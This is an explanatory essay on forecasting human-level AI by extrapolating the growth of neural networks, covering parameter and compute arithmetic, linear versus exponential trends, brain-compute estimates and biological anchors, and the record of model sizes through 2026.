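# Extrapolating the growth of neural networks to human-level AI

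## Model size, growth rates and two ways to extend a trend

One way to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level is to extrapolate the growth of neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. For more than a decade, developers have increased the size of the largest networks, and the computation used to train them, by large factors in most years. A forecaster measures this growth, chooses a size or score that would count as human level, assumes the growth will continue, and calculates when it will reach that level.

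Forecasters who extrapolate the growth of neural networks have reached very different dates for human-level AI, sometimes from the same data. Much of the disagreement comes from extending different quantities or using different kinds of curve.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Most of these forecasts concern language models, which are networks that process and produce text. The usual examples are OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Next-word prediction is still the first stage of training for later GPT models.

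A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are multipliers on the connections between one layer of the network and the next, so a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 4,000 has about 4 million of them. For the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the size as roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the model's width (how many numbers it carries from layer to layer for each piece of text). GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so this formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the 175 billion reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

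Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues collected 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

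training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiplied 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to do that many.

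The rule leaves out the attention operation, by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically takes under a tenth of the total computation. A mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, needs a bigger adjustment. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, explains that only the active parameters count. With those provisos, the rule is accurate enough for regulators. An example in European Union guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is given as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the product of those two numbers.

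Loss is the average error a model makes in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its error is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate", with the minus sign dropped. Loss is the average of these errors over every token in a test text. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one half, the error is 0.69; at one tenth it is 2.30, and at certainty it is zero. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of 10, as if the model were choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats loss and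 perplexity as equivalent measures.

Parameters, tokens and compute are inputs to training, while loss is a result. Loss does not measure whether a model can do a piece of work, as Raschka points out, although the two have moved together so far. The inputs can also grow at different rates. A developer can double training compute by doubling either the parameters or the tokens and keeping the other fixed. (Compute-optimal training, discussed later, concerns the best split.) The growth rate of one of these quantities therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the others.

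### Constant amounts and constant factors

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year. Something that starts at 100 and gains 50 a year reaches 600 after ten years. If it instead grows by half each year, it also reaches 150 after the first year, but it reaches about 5,770 after ten.

Under exponential growth the time that a quantity takes to double never changes. Forecasters often quote this doubling time in place of the yearly factor, and converting one into the other takes a single division:

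doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (yearly factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Since ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 4.4 is 1.482, the doubling time is 0.47 years, or about 5.6 months.

Exponential growth appears as an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, but as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at N₀ and multiplies by g each year, it is N₀ × gᵗ after t years, and its logarithm is log N₀ + t × log g. This is the equation of a straight line with slope log g, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

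Straight lines are also much easier to fit than curves. *Trying to fit exponential data* (2025), a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, recommends taking logarithms for this reason, but warns that nothing grows exponentially forever.

The habit has left "linear" with two meanings. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the notes to one figure describe a "linear trendline" through the logarithms of the lengths of task that AI models can complete, so the trend in the lengths themselves is exponential. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, uses both meanings in consecutive sentences. It describes its main fit, an exponential curve, as "linear with a log y axis", then lists linear curves among those that fit badly. A reader cannot tell from the phrase "extrapolated linearly" alone which of two very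 different forecasts to expect.

A third straight line relates loss to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when researchers plot the two on logarithmic axes, the part of the loss that more compute can remove falls along a nearly straight line. This line does not include time, so a forecaster still needs to know how fast compute will grow.

From here on, linear extrapolation means adding a constant amount each year, which gives a straight line on an ordinary axis. Exponential extrapolation means multiplying by a constant factor each year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

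### When would a model reach 100 trillion parameters?

The difference is easiest to see in an example that extends the trend in parameter counts to 100 trillion. *Trillions of Parameters*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that GPT-3's successor was once rumoured to be that size. The example uses four models. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts it at 1.8 trillion.

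Start with linear extrapolation. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3 the size rose by 173.5 billion in about 15 months, or 139 billion a year. GPT-3 was 99,825 billion short of the target. At 139 billion a year that takes 719 years, and the model arrives around 2740. (Anyone who forgets that the increase took 15 months, and adds all of it every calendar year, gets 575 years, which is not much more help.)

The same two models can also be extrapolated by holding the growth factor constant. Going from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters in 15 months is growth by a factor of 117, or 45 a year. The target is 571 times the size of GPT-3, so reaching it would take ln 571 ÷ ln 45 = 1.67 years. This puts the forecast at January 2022, seven centuries earlier than the previous type of curve gives for the same two models.

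The projected date also depends on the period used to measure growth. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, size grew by a factor of nearly 1,500 in two years, or 38.7 a year. At that rate, the remaining factor of 571 would take 1.74 years, until February 2022. The analyst Linley Gwennap gave a similar rate for language models at the time, around 40 times a year, in *Smaller chips bigger packages even bigger headaches*, an article from the IET, a British engineering society. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, however, size grew only about tenfold in 2.75 years, or 2.33 times a year. The target is 56 times the size of GPT-4, so reaching it at that rate would take 4.7 years from March 2023, until December 2027.

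| Models that set the rate | Extrapolation | Growth per year | Date for 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | linear | +139 billion | around 2740 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | linear | +591 billion | around 2189 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | exponential | × 45 | January 2022 |
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | exponential | × 38.7 | February 2022 |
| GPT-1 to GPT-4 | exponential | × 7.6 | March 2025 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | exponential | × 2.33 | December 2027 |

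Extrapolating from a very short period can produce almost any forecast. The February 2021 blog post *Moore's Law, but on Spice* used a three-month period in which model size had grown about tenfold. At that rate, models would have reached 1,600 trillion parameters by the end of 2021, sixteen times the target in the table. The blogger rightly doubted that the pattern would continue.

The forecasts that rely on GPT-4 have a further weakness, because its size is an estimate. If the true figure were half the estimate, or 900 billion parameters, the growth rate since GPT-3 would be lower and there would be further to go, so the forecast date would move from December 2027 to early 2031. If it were twice the estimate, the date would move to March 2026. An error of a factor of two is not large for an unpublished number, but it shifts the date by years because a mistake about the growth rate compounds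 in an exponential extrapolation.

The exponential curve describes the early years better than the linear one, but it also failed as a forecast. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about 125 times the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a forecaster in 2019 who expected the same increase again would have guessed far too low. An exponential forecast assumes a constant growth factor, but the factor fell from 45 a year to 2.33, and after GPT-4, by Erdil's estimates, the leading models became smaller for a time.

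Growth may also follow a third pattern, an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The METR paper, the source of the task lengths mentioned earlier, notes that the early part of such a curve looks very much like an exponential, and that until the levelling begins, the data give almost no indication of when it will come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports an S-shaped model that fits METR's data more closely than METR's own exponential does, but the model has more adjustable numbers, which nearly always improve a fit. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for one curve over the other, even though the two diverge in the years being forecast.

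### The threshold

To get a date from a steady growth rate, we need to know what level the growth has to reach. Here, human level means the ability to do most mental work about as well as skilled people do it. There is no agreed test for this, and no agreed number of parameters, amount of compute or value of the loss that corresponds to it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that extending a steady trend line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but that the main difficulty is knowing which level on the line corresponds to an important change in the world.

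Forecasters who extrapolate parameter counts have often set their target by counting the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, and treating one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. *Moore's Law, but on Spice* multiplies 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 700 trillion, seven times the target used above. The delay this adds depends on the growth curve. With exponential growth of 38.7 times a year, it is only six months. At 2.33 times a year, it is 2.3 years, which moves the date from December 2027 to early 2030. On the linear extrapolation from GPT-2 and GPT-3, it is more than 4,000 years.

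Fast exponential growth thus means that an error in the threshold changes the forecast date relatively little, which partly explains why people have been willing to give dates based on such rough brain comparisons. The forecast can still be far off if parameter count is the wrong quantity to use. The 700 trillion figure assumes that a synapse does about the same work as a parameter, which the blog post itself flags as a big "if". If that assumption is wrong, a model could pass 700 trillion parameters and remain well short of human level, or reach human level with a small fraction of them.

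## The argument from exponential growth to human-level AI

Forecasters who expect exponential growth to produce human-level AI within a few decades often begin by explaining why many people don't believe them. They say people intuitively extend trends in straight lines. Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for this, but it supports less of the argument than the forecasters often think.

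### Why exponential forecasts seem implausible

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponentially growing series, either as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to guess a later value by intuition. The guesses were far too low. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Researchers now call this tendency exponential growth bias.

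Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and then rises to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. It multiplies by e (about 2.72) every year, so in 1980 it reaches 22,026. They also summarise the 1975 results in a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of eᵇ a year, people extend it as if the factor were

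α × e^(βb)

where β is typically about 0.20 for people who see numbers and 0.04 for people who see a graph. The other term, α, varies from person to person and is usually 1 or slightly more. In the example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would multiply 148 by e^0.2 five times and answer 403, less than 2 per cent of the right figure. Even linear extrapolation does better. Adding the last year's gain of 93 five more times gives 613.

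A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, reports that people do not guess better when shown a longer series. Changing how the growth is presented does help. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, such as land per person in place of population, the best quarter of the students predicted correctly. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports a similar gain from quoting doubling times. When told that an infection was growing by 26 per cent a day, 90 per cent of participants gave biased answers, and the median guess was 15,000 cases when the true figure was about a million. When told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same growth, 67 per cent gave biased answers and the median guess rose to 256,000.

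The bias also appears in estimates of real events. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost linearly. They overestimated the cases on the first three days and underestimated them on the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

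The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil had already criticized technology forecasts in general for this weakness. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of progress with a "historical exponential" one. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people who judge by recent experience expect the present pace to continue. Kurzweil thought the pace was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

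The arithmetic roughly works. If the rate starts at one year of progress per year and doubles every decade, the total over a century is (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years, and Kurzweil believed that the acceleration was speeding up. But "a year of progress" has no agreed unit. Kurzweil could measure computer speed per thousand dollars, which he plotted for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. This is good evidence that the price-performance of computers grew exponentially, but it doesn't directly measure the size of neural networks or what they can do.

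Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaGo, repeated the complaint in a September 2025 essay, this time about AI. The essay discusses trends in measured capability, such as the length of task a model can complete. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI bubble to early 2020, when politicians and journalists failed to act on a pandemic whose scale was already clear from the exponential trend.

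Epidemiologists know why infections grow exponentially at first, since every case causes more cases, and why the growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. Nobody has an equally secure account of why AI should keep growing at a constant rate, which weakens the comparison with the pandemic. The experiments do not provide one, because the experimenters chose the curve. Timmers and Wagenaar even began their question "If nothing will stop this decreasing trend". Participants who answered badly had misjudged an exponential they were looking at, but someone who doubts that AI will follow an exponential for another ten years may not be making that mistake.

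Exponential growth bias gives a reason to distrust one kind of argument for long timelines. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes how the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how much of the way to human level the field had come in the previous twenty years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. This is a linear extrapolation of progress as experts perceive it, and their perceptions could easily have the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria found. Sceptical forecasts can therefore be badly made, but the optimistic forecast still needs its own supporting argument.

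### The four premises

That argument has four premises, and later sections refer to them by number. Here each is in its strongest form.

1. Scale has grown exponentially. The best-supported version concerns training compute, which has multiplied by about 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, through large changes in the design of networks.
2. The growth will continue long enough. It does not have to continue forever, only until it reaches the scale that premise 3 specifies. Kurzweil adds that when one way of making computers stops improving, engineers switch to another, and counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such method.
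3. Some identifiable scale suffices for human-level capability. The human brain is a finite physical object that does human mental work, so a finite amount of computation must be enough, and neuroscience offers a way of estimating how much.
4. Capability follows scale without long delay. Programmers do not have to work out by hand how to do each task, because training finds the program. When enough computation becomes available, researchers soon learn to use it, as they did when graphics processors made neural-network ideas from the 1990s practical.

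Premises 1 and 2 give the date when developers will reach any given scale. Premise 3 specifies which scale to use, and premise 4 is needed to get from that date to a date for human-level AI. If premise 4 is false and the right methods take decades to find, the calculation gives only the earliest possible date.

The argument also has to use the same quantity throughout, but its best-known versions compare the brain with computers in at least three ways: by operations per second, number of connections, and computation over a lifetime.

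### Operations per second

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential estimate of the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and movements a second. At roughly 100 computer instructions per detection, matching it would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so Moravec scaled this figure up to nearly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

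Kurzweil instead counted the brain's connections, estimating that a hundred trillion of them, each handling 200 signals a second, perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. As Erdil recounts, Kurzweil combined an estimate of about 10¹⁶ with Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. He has kept to that date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", a stricter test than doing most mental work.

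*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the most thorough examination of such figures. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Carlsmith's main version supposes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The signalling rate is hundreds of times lower than Kurzweil's, but Carlsmith allows more computation per signal, so the range includes Kurzweil's total.

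Moravec's calculation is an example of the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations a second. Carlsmith only briefly discusses a fourth method, based on how much information passes between parts of the brain.

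Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations, and acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also notes that it is easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is necessary. An estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computation that should be enough, but a machine that works differently from a brain could need less.

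The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If computer speed per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil thought it was doing in 2001, computers reach the top of the range 13 years after the bottom. If it doubles every two years, the gap is 27 years.

Computers had already reached these speeds when the report came out. A V100, a graphics processor then common in AI research, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost around $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost about a billion dollars. Neither machine could do what a person can, because nobody had the software. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware alone would not be enough. Moravec thought that computer power set the pace of progress, and Kurzweil allowed about ten years between brain-like hardware in 2020 and the AI to go with it. Those ten years are the "without long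 delay" of premise 4, and they were a judgement rather than the result of extrapolating a growth curve.

### Is a synapse a parameter?

Some forecasters treat one synapse as one parameter because both determine how strongly one unit affects another, and both change with learning. On this assumption, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections become a target of 100 trillion parameters.

Even the number of synapses in the brain is uncertain. In a 2015 comparison of brains and neural networks, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers gives the adult brain 86 billion neurons and about 10 trillion synapses. But Dettmers also says that a quarter of the neurons are in the cerebrum and have 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each, which makes 100 to 320 trillion synapses there alone. The other three-quarters are in the cerebellum and, at Dettmers's figure of 25,000 synapses each, would add about 1,600 trillion.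 A forecaster could use Dettmers's figures to set a target of 10 trillion synapses or well over 1,000 trillion.

Dettmers's deeper objection is that a neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Neurons receive signals on branching fibres called dendrites, and recordings published in 2013 showed that dendrites produce their own electrical spikes and process information before it reaches the cell body. Dettmers argues that this makes one neuron about as complex as a small convolutional network, then the standard type of neural network for recognising images. Neurons also learn when they are not firing, and change which of their genes are active as they work. Dettmers therefore estimates that the brain performs around 10²¹ FLOP per second, 100,000 times Kurzweil's figure, and considers a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by machines more intelligent than people) unlikely this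 century.

Dettmers asserts that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about every year, so that Kurzweil, relying on the neuroscience of 2005, had less than 1 per cent of what was available ten years later. This part of the case is weak because it is itself an exponential extrapolation of something nobody can measure. The dendrites are better evidence, but they show how the brain does its work, and an AI system could do the same work differently. Aircraft designers do not need to simulate every air current around a bird's wing, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Carlsmith makes the more general point that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way.

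GPT-3 could write fluent English with less than 0.2 per cent of 100 trillion parameters. Perhaps language needs only a small part of the brain, or perhaps one parameter can do the work of many synapses. Nobody can tell which, so the synapse count is a poor threshold even for someone who otherwise accepts premise 3.

An estimate of the brain's speed also doesn't imply a particular number of parameters. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 trillion parameters that produces five tokens a second performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's central figure. A model with one trillion parameters performs the same number if it produces 500 tokens a second.

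### Training costs more than running

Brain comparisons based on speed estimate the computing power needed to run a human-level system, but a developer has to train the system first, which can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. By this standard, training a human-level system would require far more computing power than a computer that only matches the brain's speed could provide.

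The simplest way to include training in the comparison is to count childhood and education as the brain's training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a third as much, but nobody thought GPT-3 was a third of the way to being an educated adult. Either the brain learns much more efficiently than GPT-3 did, or evolution did much of the brain's training before birth.

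Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for both possibilities in a 2020 draft report on biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation is needed. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level capability, although Cotra mostly based the forecast on imagined models that can do human work.

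Cotra first estimated the compute needed to run the model. She took Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and raised it to about 10¹⁶, to allow for artificial designs being less efficient than the brain. She then estimated the compute needed to train the model, using six anchors and giving each a probability of being the right guide.

| Anchor | Where the training compute comes from | Weight |
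|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on very long examples | 10% |
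| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the rest for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

In the three neural-network anchors, training compute is the compute needed to run the model for one second, times the length of an example in seconds, times the number of examples. The number of examples is estimated from how data needs grew with network size in earlier experiments. The length of an example, called the horizon, is roughly how much experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might need months of experience per example. Every tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies training compute by ten.

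Cotra then assumed that the compute required for training would halve every two to three years as methods improved, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that developers would increase spending on their largest models until the cost approached 1 per cent of a large country's economy. For each year, Cotra calculated the probability that someone could afford the training, which passed one half around 2050.

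A forecaster could instead apply the growth rate in premise 1 to these anchors. Erdil dates the first models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to around 2023. If training compute keeps multiplying by 4.4 a year, it grows tenfold every 1.55 years. Training would then reach 10³⁰ FLOP in 2032 and the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2049. The 2049 date depends on a very strong version of premise 2, because the training run would have to be 10¹⁷ times as large as those of 2023.

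### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain also uses about 20 watts of power, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and AI systems use energy so differently that the figure for one is no use for estimating the other. Yudkowsky held that the same is true of computation. How much an AI system needs depends on its design, and the less its designers understand about intelligence, the more computation they will need to compensate. He concluded that nobody could infer the computation required for human-level AI from the brain, because nobody knew what the first such design would be.

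Yudkowsky also objected that people had been making forecasts of this kind since Moravec's in the 1980s, each time with a new biological quantity. He argued that these forecasts, including Cotra's, tended to put human-level AI about thirty years away.

The analogy with electric power is a weaker objection than it looks. A lack of power had never held AI back, but neural networks had for years become more capable with more training compute, which gave a reason to think that some amount of compute would matter. Cotra also used six anchors rather than a single comparison, and they span a factor of about 10¹⁷, so they don't give a falsely precise estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way of putting rough bounds on the date.

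But a wide range doesn't make the central estimate reliable if the weights are guesses, and Cotra had no experimental basis for giving the medium horizon 30 per cent and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. Yudkowsky's criticism is right on this point, because biology supplies the list of possible thresholds but the choice among them depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement. Yudkowsky himself expected human-level AI sooner than 2050, so he was not arguing for complacency.

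### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, has not come yet, but he expected the hardware by about 2020. Whether that forecast came true depends on the measure. The supercomputer Fugaku comfortably exceeded 10¹⁶ operations per second. However, Kurzweil's trend was in speed per thousand dollars, and a $10,000 processor with 10¹⁴ FLOP per second provides 10¹³ per thousand dollars. This is a thousandth of 10¹⁶, or ten years behind a trend that should double every year.

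The timing of recent progress is weak evidence for the forecast. Computers as fast as the low estimates for the brain became affordable to research groups around 2020, and within a few years language models could hold a conversation, write programs and pass examinations. This is what we would expect if premise 4 were true and the delay were short. But the brain comparison does not imply what AI should be able to do at a tenth or a half of the required scale, so a forecaster with a threshold a thousand times higher could also claim these models as early signs of human-level AI.

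Within two years, in August 2022, Cotra brought the median forward from 2050 to 2040. Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years now looks much too cautious. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required for language modelling had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. The estimate is for predicting text, and the gain on other kinds of work may have been different, but an error that large would bring the forecast forward by years whichever anchor was right.

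The lifetime anchor has had the clearest test. In March 2025 Erdil listed what should be enough to build a network that can do any mental task a brain can: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run it, 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers already had everything except the algorithm. Erdil took the lack of superhuman systems at the time as evidence that existing algorithms were worse than the brain's in many areas.

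This is evidence against the expectation that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2023. It does not refute the more careful version of premise 3, in which the brain is proof that such a budget is enough for some algorithm, but the date now depends on when researchers find one. Erdil made a rough estimate of that too. The genome is small, so the algorithm it encodes must be compact, and evolution cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find it. AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ in total, at the high end of Erdil's estimate, and would use about a thousand times more by 2030. If the discovery is equally likely to come at any of the fifteen factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, there is a 20 per cent chance that it comes in the three that developers would cover by 2030.

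Erdil halved this to 10 per cent in case the model was wrong, but then argued that the real probability was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute than a brain does, both to train a system and to run it. He expected the first human-level systems to work that way. If they do, training them will take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and we can't use the brain to estimate how much more.

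## How parameter counts grew, and how far forecasts of them missed

Premise 1 of the argument, that scale has grown exponentially, was true of parameter counts for only about three years. The largest language models grew roughly 1,500-fold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020, then tripled in 2021. Growth has since slowed so much that forecasts based on the early rate were too high by a factor of 50 or more.

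### The record from 2018 to 2026

The early figures are the most reliable because developers published them. The chip company Cerebras (2021) listed several in a conference talk. Google's BERT-Large had 340 million parameters in 2018, and its T5 had 11 billion in 2019. Microsoft's T-NLG had 17 billion in early 2020, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a few months later. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion in October 2021, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022.

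GPT-4 has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and was the first model whose size OpenAI kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

The leading models then shrank. In December 2024 Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, which would make the best models up to ten times smaller than GPT-4. The estimates are based on speed and price, since a larger network takes longer to produce each token and costs more to run. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with calculations of how fast current chips could run networks of various sizes, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, give or take a factor of two.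 Published models support these estimates, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, because anyone can download them and count their parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1 trillion (Chen, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*). DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 1.6 trillion by April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion that July. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 because the company made it by training K3 further (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

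The figures for closed models are much weaker. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, is the only head of a leading American developer in this record who states sizes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports him saying in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters. In September he said Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Grok 5 was due in early 2026 but had still not appeared on 7 December, when 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reviewed the delay.

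Outsiders have to estimate the parameter counts that developers don't disclose. The analysis firm TechInsights (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with "an estimated 10 trillion parameters" but gives no method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) more carefully estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A network can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more of these facts should be larger. Li asked models 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of little-known institutions, then fitted a line relating the scores of open-weight models to the logarithm of their sizes. Li used this line to convert a closed model's score into an approximate size.

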